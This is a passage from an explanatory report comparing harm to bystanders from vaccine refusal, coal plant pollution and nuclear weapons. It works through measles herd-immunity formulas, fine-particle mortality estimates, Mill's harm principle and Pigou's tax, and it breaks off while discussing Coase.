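# Harm to people who did not choose the risk: nuclear proliferation, pollution and compulsory vaccination compared

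## What spillover harm is and why these three cases are compared

Spillover harm is harm from someone's choice that falls on people who took no part in it. Economists call it a negative externality, and their standard example is air pollution, because neither the firm that burns the coal nor the customer who buys the electricity pays for the illness the smoke causes. Philosophers and lawyers who study such harm ask what people owe to those they endanger and when a government may step in. This report compares three very different cases, in which some families refuse a vaccine, power plants emit smoke, and a few states have acquired nuclear weapons.

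Michael Bangerter and Josh Valdez, of Riverton, Utah, kept their twins at home for months because measles was spreading and the babies were too young for the vaccine. When Lincoln and Lola were five months old and case numbers seemed to be improving, their parents took them to an aquarium. Someone with measles was there at about the same time on 2 March 2026, and the parents found out a week later, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *These Utah parents were 'very cautious'* (2026). That visitor had probably not had both doses of the vaccine, because people with two doses made up only 4% of more than 4,300 US cases in 2025 and the first half of 2026, KFF Health News reported. This doesn't mean that anyone had refused the vaccine, since some patients are themselves too young for it. For most Americans, as Caitlin Owens (2026) writes in *America's measles return leaves infants vulnerable*,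 going without the measles vaccine is a choice, though one that parents make for their children, but infants under six months have no such choice. Among children under five who caught measles in the United States in 2026, 17% needed hospital care.

In 2009, pregnant women in Warren County, New Jersey, lived downwind of the Portland Generating Station, a coal-fired plant across the Delaware River in Pennsylvania. The plant emitted 30,465 tons of sulfur dioxide that year, more than twice as much as all of New Jersey's own power plants together. The economist Muzhe Yang of Lehigh University observes that Pennsylvania had the plant's jobs and tax revenue while much of the smoke went to New Jersey. *The Impact of Prenatal Exposure to Power Plant Emissions on Birth Weight* (Yang, Bhatta and colleagues, 2017) examined births from 1990 through 2006. It found that mothers living as far as 20 to 30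 miles downwind were 6.5% more likely to have a baby of low birth weight, and about 17% more likely to have one of very low birth weight. The plant stopped burning coal in June 2014, after a federal order to cut its sulfur dioxide emissions by 81%. Yang and a colleague then compared births downwind of the plant with births elsewhere, before and after the closure, and found that the likelihood of low birth weight fell by 15% and that of preterm birth by 28%. The later result is more persuasive because a downwind district might differ from its neighbors in income or medical care, but those differences would not usually disappear when a plant closed.

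Yami Lester lost his sight to nuclear tests that Britain carried out in South Australia in 1953 while building its arsenal, according to his daughter Karina, who spoke to Democracy Now! in *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). Australia had no nuclear weapons then and has none today. Citizens of countries without nuclear weapons face a larger danger from a nuclear war between other states. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) models how soot from six possible nuclear wars would affect crops, livestock and fisheries. Soot that reaches the upper atmosphere spreads around the globe, so harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war. The paper estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Canada, which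 has no nuclear weapons, would have one of the highest rates of starvation and Australia one of the lowest, according to CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022). These results come from models of an event that has never happened. A United Nations panel is still reviewing the science and is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

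### Bystanders, risks and public bads

The twins, the woman in Warren County and Yami Lester were all bystanders, people exposed to a risk they neither chose nor controlled. The term describes a person's position in relation to a particular risk, so the same woman can be a bystander to a power plant and a source of risk to others when she drives to work.

Risk imposition is an act or omission that raises another person's chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. In September 2025, parents brought a sick, unvaccinated child to a large pediatric hospital in Utah, where the child shared the space with 11 infants too young for the vaccine. KFF Health News reports that doctors rushed to give the infants antibody infusions and that all 11 stayed healthy. The infants still faced a risk real enough for doctors to act on. The definition has to include omissions because taking a sick child to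 hospital is reasonable, and if anyone made a bad choice, it was earlier, when the child went without the vaccine.

Spillover harm is a loss that falls on someone outside a transaction and that no price includes, such as pollution's damage to a baby's lungs or birth weight. Rising rents are different. If newcomers crowd into a town, landlords gain what tenants lose, whereas no one on the other side of the transaction gains what the baby loses. Economists treat price effects like these rents separately because they work through the market and do not by themselves make it inefficient. Official accounts can also leave out spillover harm. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants in February 2026, Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* (2026) reported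 that the agency now considers what air pollution rules cost companies but no longer how they benefit public health. Without those benefits, almost any limit on pollution looks like a loss. The agency also argues, according to Nilsen's *When the EPA rolled back toxic air rules* (2026), that older rules had already cut mercury by 90% and that the remaining reduction in risk was too small to justify the expense, which is a claim about the size of the spillover that evidence could settle.

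A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group and is hard to keep from anyone; a public bad is a harm of the same kind. Smoke from the Portland plant was a public bad for the counties downwind, and famine after a nuclear war would be one for nearly the whole world. Immunity in a town is a public good. Above the herd immunity threshold, about 95% for measles, each case causes on average less than one new case, and a newborn gains protection without doing anything. Only 87% of Utah's kindergartners had their recommended vaccines in the 2024–25 school year. The size of the group matters because it determines who could act for everyone in it. A state can set vaccination rules for its own schools. Pennsylvania had little reason to protect New Jersey from the plant's smoke, so the federal government had to. No government covers all the people who would live under the soot from a nuclear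 war.

### Mill's harm principle

The best-known rule for deciding when society may restrain a person is the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that power can rightfully be used over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". A person's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Friends and officials may reason or plead with someone who is ruining his health, but they may not force him to stop.

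The principle depends on separating conduct that harms others, for which a person answers to society, from conduct that concerns only himself, in which his independence is absolute. Mill knew that almost anything a person does can affect others through him, so by the second kind he means conduct that affects only the person himself "directly, and in the first instance". He returns later in the book to the objection that such conduct can still affect others. He also counts as private anything that affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

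Under Mill's principle, harm to others creates a case for punishment, but other considerations can defeat that case. If an attempt at control would produce greater evils than it prevented, Mill thinks society should leave the matter to the person's conscience.

Mill also writes that people can do evil by failing to act and are answerable for it, but that compelling them to act calls for much more care than stopping them from acting. Refusing a vaccine looks like an omission, so compulsory vaccination would need special justification. Yet Mill lists positive acts that society may demand, including a fair share in the common defense or in other "joint work" that society needs. Keeping a population immune could well count as joint work. The same few pages therefore offer support for both sides of the dispute over compulsory vaccination.

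Mill's principle has two limits that matter for this comparison. First, he meant it for adults, and held that children need protection both from their own actions and from injury by others. A parent who refuses a vaccine for a child is deciding about the child's body as well as the neighbors' risk, so an appeal to personal liberty applies to only part of the decision. Second, Mill was writing about a society's power over its members, and it is not obvious who would take society's place if the principle were applied to states.

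### Three ways of being exposed

Mill's remark about consent suggests sorting risks by the position of the person who bears them. The easiest case is a person who consents to the risk. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible rather than certain, and the man knows the danger, others may warn him but not stop him, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

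In practice, it is often hard to separate people who chose a risk from those who did not. The Colstrip coal plant in Montana emitted nearly 60 pounds of mercury in a year, and mercury builds up in fish that people on the nearby Northern Cheyenne reservation catch and eat. The plant also provides local jobs and pays for the tribe's air monitoring. Nilsen quotes Charlene Alden, the tribe's environmental protection director, who worries about rising cancer cases and deaths at younger ages. A worker who knows the hazards and takes a job at Colstrip has perhaps accepted them for himself, but not for a neighbor's child who eats the fish.

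Other people are exposed without consent but have a practical way to protect themselves. Infants can have an early dose of the measles vaccine from the age of six months, and the Vaccine Integrity Project's *As measles spreads and holiday travel approaches* (2026) describes evidence that it gives meaningful protection, with reassuring safety data. Bangerter and Valdez had their twins vaccinated on the day the twins turned six months old. This was an easy way to reduce the risk from other people's choices, though some risk remained.

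A way to avoid a risk can demand so much that it stops being practical. Until the twins were old enough to be vaccinated, they were protected by staying indoors for months, away from close friends and some of the family. Kasey, another Utah baby, was seven weeks old in July 2026 and had not met her great-grandparents because of measles, as CBS News reported in *The measles outbreak is "slowing." A newborn's family still can't meet her* (2026). Kandace Hyland, a marketing director in Salt Lake County, could not delay daycare as some parents did. She told KFF Health News that her daycare did not track whether its staff were vaccinated, and when she asked for a rule requiring it during outbreaks, the state's licensing office replied that it had no authority to make one. Avoiding a risk is hardly practical if it means a parent loses their job. Where to draw the line is partly a moral judgment,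 because it decides whether the person who creates a risk or the person exposed to it should bear the burden of avoiding the harm.

Some people neither consent to a risk nor have a practical way to avoid it. Infants under six months are one example. Another is the child of the woman in Warren County. The woman could in theory have moved, but only if she had known about the danger, and the plant had been running for more than fifty years before New Jersey petitioned the federal government about it in 2010. A Canadian could emigrate to Australia to improve the odds of surviving a nuclear winter, but few people would consider that practical.

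People who have consented to a risk have no complaint about being exposed to it. Where people can easily protect themselves, a government can often do enough by telling them how and helping them do it. These three cases are harder because the bystanders have not consented and cannot easily protect themselves, so either the person making the choice gives it up or the bystander bears the risk. Bargaining will not help, since the infant cannot speak, the mother does not know about the risk, and the Canadian has no vote in the countries that might fight. Requiring everyone's consent in advance would go too far, because it would give each person a veto over driving, heating and most other ordinary activities.

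### Refusal is the source, compulsion the remedy

Nuclear proliferation and pollution are sources of spillover harm, whereas compulsory vaccination is a proposed remedy for one such source, the refusal of vaccination. Compulsory vaccination is a legal duty to be vaccinated, usually enforced by a fine or by exclusion from a service such as school rather than by physical force. Refusing vaccination therefore corresponds to emitting smoke from a chimney, and a school's vaccination requirement corresponds to an emissions limit or a treaty against nuclear weapons.

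The remedy can itself impose a risk. The measles vaccine gives some children a fever and, very rarely, causes a severe allergic reaction. Many parents who refuse it fear that it causes autism, which large studies have refuted. But a legal duty to vaccinate would still impose the real risks on some children whose parents would have declined the vaccine. Utah avoids this conflict by letting parents claim an exemption for personal, religious or medical reasons, which leaves infants at greater risk of measles. The other remedies can also do harm. Closing a plant can put its workers out of a job, and a state that gives up nuclear weapons may find it harder to deter an attack.

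The differences between the cases are a reason to compare them. Measles passes from one person to another, and doctors can sometimes trace the contact. Harm from smoke shows up as a shift in the statistics for thousands of births, and no mother can prove that smoke harmed her own child. Nuclear war may never come, but it could kill billions. Governments can restrain families and firms, but no authority can restrain the nine nuclear-armed states in the same way. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. As Democracy Now! reported, 101 countries have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons or are in the process of joining, and none of the nine is among them. A principle that seems right for measles may fail for warheads, and if it does, it probably depended on something specific to measles.

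Each case raises the same three questions. How does the harm reach bystanders? Does exposing bystanders to the risk wrong them, even if one person's share is tiny or the harm never happens? And what may others do to the people who expose them? The answer to the second question does not settle the third. Someone might think that a parent who refuses the vaccine wrongs the infant next door and still oppose a fine, as Mill would if enforcing it did more damage than the refusal. Conversely, a government might tax smoke without believing that the chimney's owner had wronged anyone.

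## How refusing a vaccine raises other people's risk

A child who has not had the measles vaccine puts other people at risk only if exposed to the virus. An exposed child will probably fall ill and spread the virus through the air by coughing and sneezing. According to the CDC (2026), the US public health agency, a person can catch measles just by being in a room where a patient has been. Patients become contagious about four days before the rash appears, so a child with what looks like a cold may still be at school. The people that child infects fall ill about two weeks after the child does.

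A refusal therefore harms other people only if the virus arrives, the child catches it and meets someone who isn't immune, and that person falls ill or passes it on. Often at least one of these things doesn't happen, but the refusal makes the child much more likely to catch the virus. How much this raises the risk to everyone else depends on how many of them are immune, and epidemiologists have a simple formula for that.

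### The reproduction number and the threshold

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. For measles the usual estimate is 12 to 18, among the highest of any common disease that a vaccine can prevent. The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number one patient infects given the immunity that already exists. If a share c of the population has had the vaccine, and the vaccine works in a share e of those people, then a share ec is immune and 1 − ec is not. When everyone mixes evenly, only that remaining share of a patient's contacts can catch the disease, so

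R = R0(1 − ec).

An R of 2 means that one case leads to two, then four, then eight. If R is below 1, each round of infection is on average smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Setting R equal to 1 and solving for c gives the coverage at which growth stops:

c = (1 − 1/R0)/e.

The top of this fraction is the herd immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune. Dividing by e raises the figure because some vaccinated people do not become immune. According to the CDC, measles vaccine is 97% effective with two doses and 93% with one. With two doses, coverage must be about 94.5% if R0 is 12 and about 97.4% if R0 is 18. The familiar target of 95% is near the bottom of this range. With one dose, coverage would have to be 98.6% if R0 is 12 and more than 100%, which is impossible, if R0 is 18.

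The range of 12 to 18 for R0 is uncertain. In *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to 172 surveys of measles antibodies in people's blood. Only 22 of the estimates fell between 12 and 18. Three quarters were lower, and the highest was 147. The estimates vary partly because R0 depends on how people live as well as on the virus. Weak data probably contributes too, since a few estimates were below 1, and at that level measles could not have kept spreading in those places even without a vaccine. Giving two doses to 86% of people would be enough to prevent sustained spread if R0 were 6, but even giving them to everyone would not be enough if R0 were above about 33.

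Bystanders' risk starts to rise before coverage falls below the threshold. When R is below 1, each arrival of the virus still starts a short chain of cases. Counting the first patient, the average chain has 1 + R + R² + … cases, or 1/(1 − R). With an R0 of 15, the threshold is about 96.2%. Chains average about 4 cases at 98% coverage and about 9 at 97%. The average number of people who fall ill each time the virus arrives therefore more than doubles when coverage drops by that one percentage point, even though the town is still above the threshold.

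Herd immunity can mean either the threshold or this gradual protection, as Fine, Eames and Heymann explain in *Herd Immunity* (2011). *Global control of COVID-19* describes a 1923 experiment that shows the gradual kind, in which the bacteriologists Topley and Wilson exposed cages of mice to a lethal infection. The death rate was about 97% in cages where no mice were immunized and 33% in cages where all of them were. If immunity protected only the animal that had it, a cage with one third of its mice immunized should have had a death rate of about 76%. The actual rate was about 57%, so the immunized mice were also protecting the others. People in a well-vaccinated town get the same protection, including families that refuse the vaccine and so don't contribute to it.

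### Why averages mislead

The formula assumes that everyone mixes evenly, but children spend much of the day with others from their own school. With two doses of vaccine, it gives these values of R for different levels of coverage:

| Share vaccinated | R if R0 is 12 | R if R0 is 15 | R if R0 is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 85% | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
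| 50% | 6.2 | 7.7 | 9.3 |

Suppose a town has ten schools of equal size. In nine of them every pupil has had the vaccine, and in the tenth only half have. The town's average of 95% meets the usual target. But if R0 is 15 and pupils mix only within their own schools, R is about 0.45 in each of the nine schools and about 7.7 in the tenth. One case there could start an outbreak that continues until few pupils are left to infect. Those pupils also have baby brothers and sisters, and they share buses and sports teams with children from the other nine schools, about 3% of whom are not immune despite vaccination.

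Real populations fall somewhere between perfect mixing and complete separation. Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, multiplied R by a factor that grows when unvaccinated people live near one another and have most of their contacts close to home. With an R0 of 15 and 95% of people immune through vaccination, R was 0.75 when unvaccinated people were scattered at random. In the most clustered case, where an unvaccinated person's nearest neighbors were twice as likely as average to be unvaccinated, R rose to about 1.3 if people's contacts were as local as surveys had found in southern China. In simulations, one imported case started an outbreak 23% of the time with this kind of clustering and almost never without it.

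When contacts were based on American cell phone data, which showed people traveling farther, the same clustering raised R only to 0.93. Clustering is therefore most dangerous in groups that live close together and keep largely to themselves. In 2014, a large Amish community in Ohio had a measles outbreak of 380 cases. Vaccination coverage there may have been as low as 8%, while more than 92% of kindergartners statewide had been vaccinated.

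### New York in 2018–19

The CDC counted 381 measles cases in the United States in 2018 and 1,274 in 2019, and New York was the center of the outbreak. In June 2019 the state legislature ended religious exemptions from its school vaccination law. Amish parents and schools sued, and the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the law in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), which cites much of the evidence legislators had considered.

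At least 285 New York schools had vaccination rates below 85% in data from 2013 and 2014, including 170 with rates below 70%. In six schools in Rockland County, where the outbreak was worst, up to 20% of students had religious exemptions. Yet across the state's private and parochial schools, only 1.53% of students used the exemption shortly before the repeal, up from 0.54%. A legislator who looked only at the statewide share could easily have concluded that religious exemptions posed little danger.

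New York City's health department traced 44 measles cases to one child with a religious exemption. Of the patients, 26 were students who also had religious exemptions. The first child need not have infected them all directly. If each patient infects slightly more than three others, three rounds of infection can produce 44 cases in about six weeks. A chain of this size would not be surprising in a school where 20% of students are unvaccinated and R0 is 15, because the formula gives an R of about 3.4.

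The figure of 44 comes from a transcript of the state Senate's debate, so it is a legislator's account of what the health department found. The court's opinion does not identify the other 18 patients. Some may have been infants or people whose vaccine had failed, and others may have been unvaccinated for some other reason. The case shows how far the virus can spread from one unvaccinated child, but it does not show how many of those infected were bystanders.

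The Amish plaintiffs argued that their small, remote communities posed less risk than the much larger number of children across the state with medical exemptions. Isolation does make the virus less likely to arrive or to spread to outsiders. But nearly all the children in their schools were unvaccinated, so if the virus did arrive, R would be close to R0. The court cited recent outbreaks in Amish communities as evidence that isolation had not kept disease out.

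### The United States in 2026

The United States eliminated measles in 2000, meaning that the virus had stopped spreading continuously within the country, although travelers still brought it in. On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), part of the World Health Organization, withdrew elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia after finding that the same lineage of the virus had circulated in each country without a break for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). A lineage is unlikely to survive 12 months, or about 26 rounds of infection, unless each case causes about one more on average.

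By 3 December 2026 the CDC had confirmed 6,943 measles cases for the year, three times as many as in all of 2025 and the most since 1991. It had also recorded 775 hospitalized patients and 12 deaths (Xinhua, *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026*, 2026). State health departments counted at least 15 deaths, and officials are still working on a standard definition of a measles death (Parkinson, *Measles Update*, 2026).

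The true number of infections is almost certainly higher than the known count, because some patients never see a doctor. Researchers think an outbreak on the Utah-Arizona border may be three or four times its known size (Shastri, 2026, *There are already more U.S. measles cases this year*). Early findings suggest that the 2025 outbreak in Texas was nearly twice as large as its 762 known cases.

Vaccination among US kindergartners fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26. If R0 is 12 and the whole population had the same vaccination rates as kindergartners, that decline would raise R from 0.92 to 1.24, and outbreaks grow when R is above 1. This calculation is only an illustration, since most older Americans have immunity from vaccination or from having had measles as children. The clustering of unvaccinated people probably explains more of the year's cases than the national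 decline does. Parkinson reports that 95% of those cases belonged to outbreaks of three or more related cases. PAHO therefore asks for 95% coverage with two doses in every community, which is much stricter than 95% for a country as a whole.

### Who remains exposed

Infants usually get the measles vaccine at about 12 months, unless they receive an early dose. Doctors do not give it to pregnant women or to people with severely weakened immune systems, such as some cancer patients, because it contains a live, weakened virus. These people depend on the immunity of those around them. On 1 December 2026 Wisconsin announced its first death from congenital measles, in which a mother passes the infection to her baby before birth.

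People who have done everything that public health officials ask can also be at risk. In a school of 1,000 pupils with 95% coverage, 50 have not had the measles vaccine, and about 28 others have had both doses without becoming immune. More than a third of the pupils who could catch measles are therefore vaccinated, and few of them know that they are at risk. Only about 2% of actual measles patients in 2026 had had both doses, probably because most outbreaks occur where many people are unvaccinated.

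Mark Roberts, a physician who led a public health modeling laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, calls all these people "innocent bystanders". In his team's models, they bear the brunt of outbreaks early on. He told Shastri that some people liken going without a vaccine to going without a seat belt, but he thinks it is more like driving without brakes, because the driver may hit someone else. The comparison is fair for measles, although an unvaccinated child endangers others only after catching the virus, while a car without brakes is dangerous on almost every trip.

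The person whom a refusal exposes most is usually the refusing parent's own child, who is a bystander too.

### How much other people gain depends on the vaccine

Tetanus bacteria live in soil and enter the body through wounds. They do not spread between people, so an adult who refuses a tetanus vaccine puts nobody else at risk of the disease, and a parent who refuses it for a child puts only that child at risk. Tetanus cases in Amish communities therefore cannot show that unvaccinated Amish children endanger their neighbors, although the opinion in *Miller v. McDonald* lists tetanus among the diseases recently "spreading" in those communities. Young children usually receive tetanus vaccine in the same injection as vaccines against diphtheria and whooping cough, which do spread between people, so refusing the injection can still put others at risk.

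Rubella is usually mild in children, but if a woman catches it early in pregnancy, it can kill the fetus or cause deafness, blindness and heart defects. A boy gains little from the rubella vaccine himself. Most of the benefit goes to children not yet born, whose mothers he might otherwise have infected.

Some vaccines protect the people who get them better than they protect others. The injected polio vaccine is very good at preventing paralysis, but a vaccinated person can still carry the virus in the gut and pass it on. In the formula, e therefore has to measure a vaccine's effectiveness at preventing spread, which may be much lower than its effectiveness at preventing serious illness.

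This difference was central to disputes about COVID-19 vaccines. At first the vaccines made people considerably less likely to catch the virus and pass it on, but this effect faded within months, and the Omicron variant evaded much of it. Protection against severe illness lasted longer. Suppose R0 is 5 and a vaccine halves spread. The threshold formula gives a required coverage of 160%, so that vaccine alone could not produce herd immunity. Vaccinating 80% of people would still reduce R from 5 to 3, which would slow an outbreak and give hospitals more time. If the effect on spread then faded to 10%, the same coverage would reduce R only to 4.6. Someone who refused a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021 therefore probably added more to other people's risk than someone who refused it two years later.

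## How pollution from many sources adds up to harm

A coal plant adds to the risk of people downwind every day it runs, though by too little for any of them to notice, whereas an unvaccinated child endangers other people only if the virus arrives. Most of the known deaths from air pollution come from fine particles (PM2.5), which are less than 2.5 micrometers across, about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair. Inside Climate News' *Climate-Fueled Wildfires and Dust Storms Drove Up Air Pollution Around the World* describes them as a mix of soot, smoke and other substances, small enough to enter the lungs and bloodstream and damage the heart.

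Some of these particles come straight from chimneys and exhaust pipes, while others form later in the air. The University of Maryland's *U.S. Clean Energy Policy Rollbacks* (2025) explains that power plants emit sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, gases that help form PM2.5. Wind can carry the pollution hundreds of miles, and along the way it mixes with particles from traffic, farms, wildfires and other power plants. A monitor in a city measures the whole mixture, in micrograms per cubic meter of air. Epidemiologists use the yearly average as a stand-in for what residents breathe, since nobody measures each person's dose.

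### From exposure to deaths

A dose-response relation links the size of an exposure to the size of its effect. For fine particles, it comes mainly from cohort studies, in which researchers follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places. *The impact of changing exposure to PM2.5 on mortality for US diplomats* reports that one large review of such studies found an 8% rise in deaths from natural causes for every additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air, with a margin of error from 6% to 9%.

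Suppose a city has 8,000 deaths a year from natural causes, and its average particle level rises by 1 microgram. If 10 micrograms multiply deaths by 1.08, then 1 microgram multiplies them by the tenth root of 1.08:

extra deaths = 8,000 × (1.08^0.1 − 1) ≈ 62.

A newer figure should now replace the 8%. *Health risks of air pollution in Europe* (2025), guidance from the World Health Organization's (WHO) European office, recommends 10%, with a margin of error from 6% to 13%. At 10%, the same microgram causes about 77 extra deaths a year, with a range of 47 to 98. WHO considers the guidance broadly relevant outside Europe. The estimates have been rising for some time. *Expert perspectives on exposure-response functions for urban health policy* compares the latest pooled result with an earlier one of 6.2% and concludes that older estimates of the death toll may be too low.

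WHO's figure comes from *Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Matter and Mortality* (Orellano, Kasdagli and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 53 estimates and got an average of 9.5%. The individual results vary so much that, by the paper's calculation, the effect in a new population could plausibly be anything from a 3% fall in deaths to a 24% rise. The makeup of the particles and people's initial health both vary. So 77 is more reliable as an average over many cities than as a forecast for any one of them.

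Another concern is that people in polluted places may die sooner for reasons other than pollution. Orellano and colleagues judged that most of the studies had at least a moderate risk of this error because they did not account for factors such as body weight, smoking or diet. Studies that follow the same places over time, such as the study of births before and after the Portland plant stopped burning coal, avoid much of this problem. *Estimating the effect of annual PM2·5 exposure on mortality in India* used this approach, and its results were generally in line with those of the pooled cohort studies.

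Between 5 and 70 micrograms per cubic metre, reviewers have found too little evidence to reject a straight-line relationship between fine-particle concentration and harm. There is no known level in this range below which a little more smoke does no harm. WHO advises against calculating deaths below 5 micrograms because the evidence there is weaker, not because the air is known to be safe. Vaccination does have a threshold, since an outbreak that dies out at 97% coverage can grow at 90%.

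### Why nobody can name the victims

The 77 deaths are the difference between a yearly count of 8,000 and one of 8,077. Nobody in the city would notice that difference, because chance alone moves a count of that size by 90 or more in about one year out of three. Researchers can detect the effect only by pooling data on very large numbers of people. The studies that Orellano and colleagues reviewed covered nearly 950 million.

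Examining the deaths one by one would not help either, because fine particles kill through heart disease, stroke, lung disease and lung cancer, which also kill people who breathe clean air. Fewer than 1% of the 8,077 people who died did so because of the extra microgram, and a doctor could not tell whether any particular death was one of these. Those people are statistical victims, meaning the evidence shows that some people died earlier than they otherwise would have, but not which people. The number of victims is also uncertain. Everyone dies eventually, so an extra death is an earlier death, and the same statistics could describe a few people who lost many years each or a larger number who lost less time each.

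This makes it very hard for a victim's family to sue. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the death. On a simple reading, pollution would have to double a person's risk to meet that test. If risk rises 10% for every 10 micrograms, doubling it takes about 73 extra micrograms, breathed for years, which is more than the entire range WHO's figure covers.

Even if a court could establish that particles had killed someone, it would still have to decide who emitted them. New York City's health department could trace measles from one child through 44 cases, but smoke from a hundred chimneys mixes before anyone inhales it. Modelers can estimate each plant's share of a city's pollution, and so roughly how many deaths it causes, but they can't identify which people it killed. The polluter can also argue that its share is too small to matter.

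### The global death toll

The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight of all deaths worldwide. India and China each had more than 2 million of these deaths. Outdoor fine particles account for 4.9 million, smoke inside homes for 2.8 million and ozone for 470,000. These add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some deaths belong to more than one category. The 4.9 million is the best single measure of spillover harm here, because much household smoke comes from a family's own stove, although the children did not choose the fuel.

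In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Estimates 9.43 Million Fewer Annual Deaths Under WHO PM2.5 Target* (2026) reported a higher figure than the Health Effects Institute's. It describes a model in which 136 low- and middle-income countries avoid 9.43 million deaths in a year by meeting WHO's guideline for fine particles. Cleaner air cannot prevent more deaths than dirty air causes, so the model must rest on different assumptions from the Institute's, and the two figures should not be added or compared directly. Both are calculated from a dose-response relation rather than counted from death certificates.

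### Gases that accumulate

Rain and gravity remove most fine particles from the air within days or weeks. If a plant closes, the air downwind soon improves, though people's health takes longer to recover because the damage built up over years. The harm also depends on where the plant is, since a ton of sulfur dioxide does more damage upwind of a large city than upwind of open ocean.

Carbon dioxide from the same plant behaves differently because a large share of each ton is still in the atmosphere a century later. This year's emissions add to what earlier generations left behind, and cutting emissions only slows the growth of the total until emissions are close to zero. Carbon dioxide also spreads around the world, so a ton emitted in Pennsylvania warms Bangladesh as much as a ton emitted in Dhaka. The bystanders it harms include people on other continents and people not yet born.

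Because the same chimney emits both kinds of pollution, a rule aimed at one usually affects the other. A power company that burns less coal to cut its carbon dioxide also emits less sulfur dioxide.

### An estimate for the American rollbacks

In 2026 the EPA repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants, after withdrawing the scientific finding that supported them. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics research institute, estimated in *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) that the resulting air pollution would cause 95,000 premature deaths in the United States between 2032 and 2050, mostly in the Midwest and East. This total also includes the effect of a proposed weakening of the limits on other pollutants from cars. It amounts to about 5,000 deaths a year, compared with the estimated 100,000 to 200,000 early deaths that fine particles already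 cause in the country annually. For the two finished repeals alone, the institute values the added harm from air pollution at about $780 billion.

The researchers began with two computer models, one of the market for cars and light trucks and one of the electricity system. They ran each with and without the rules and compared the emissions. According to Resources for the Future's announcement of the project, the next steps were to work out how air quality would change in each county and to use the EPA's software to estimate the resulting illness and deaths. To put a dollar value on a death, analysts normally start from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

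The 95,000 deaths are in addition to any caused by the repeal of some clean energy subsidies and of a rule on pollution between states, because the comparison case already includes those changes. The comparison case also assumes that demand for electricity will grow fast, partly because of data centers. If demand grew more slowly, old coal plants would probably run less and the repeals would do less damage; the institute is testing this in a longer report. On the other hand, its models leave out heavy trucks, whose emission limits the EPA has also repealed. Any forecast of what Americans will drive in 2050 is uncertain, so I would treat the estimate as a guide to the scale of the harm.

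The EPA says the uncertainties are too large for it to put any number on the health effects. But using the low end of WHO's range instead of the middle gives about 40% fewer deaths, using the high end gives about 30% more, and neither estimate is close to zero. For the power plant repeal, the institute finds that the lost health benefits alone are worth more than double the savings the EPA expects.

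### Pigou's tax

A firm that does not pay for the harm its pollution does to others will pollute too much. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou proposed a tax equal to the marginal external damage, meaning the harm that one more ton of pollution does to other people.

Suppose a plant emits five tons of a pollutant a day, and each ton does $300 of harm to people downwind. The first ton is cheap to eliminate, and each further ton costs more.

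| Ton eliminated | Cost to the plant | Harm prevented | Plant's choice under a $300 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $300 | Eliminate |
| Second | $200 | $300 | Eliminate |
| Third | $250 | $300 | Eliminate |
| Fourth | $400 | $300 | Emit and pay |
| Fifth | $600 | $300 | Emit and pay |

The plant eliminates no pollution without a tax, but with one it spends $550 to eliminate three tons, which prevents $900 of harm, and pays $600 in tax on the other two. Eliminating the fourth ton would cost $400 and prevent only $300 of harm, so Pigou's tax is designed to leave some pollution in place. The government does not need to know the plant's cleanup costs, because the plant works them out itself.

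To set the tax, the government needs to know the harm, which it estimates using the dose-response relation. Using 10% instead of 8% for that relation raises the estimated deaths from each ton, and the part of the tax that reflects them, by about a quarter. The right tax on fine particles also varies from place to place, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. The tax goes to the government, so the people downwind, who still suffer $600 of harm a day, get nothing unless the government chooses to compensate them.

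### Coase's reply

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that Pigou's followers were mistaken to ask only how to stop A from harming B. Stopping A harms A, he wrote, so the harm is reciprocal, and the economic question is which harm is more serious. One of his examples was an English lawsuit from 1879. A confectioner had used noisy machinery for years before the doctor next door built a consulting room against the wall. The noise was a nuisance only because the two men wanted to use adjoining spaces in incompatible ways. The doctor won, and the confectioner bore the loss that came with keeping the room quiet.

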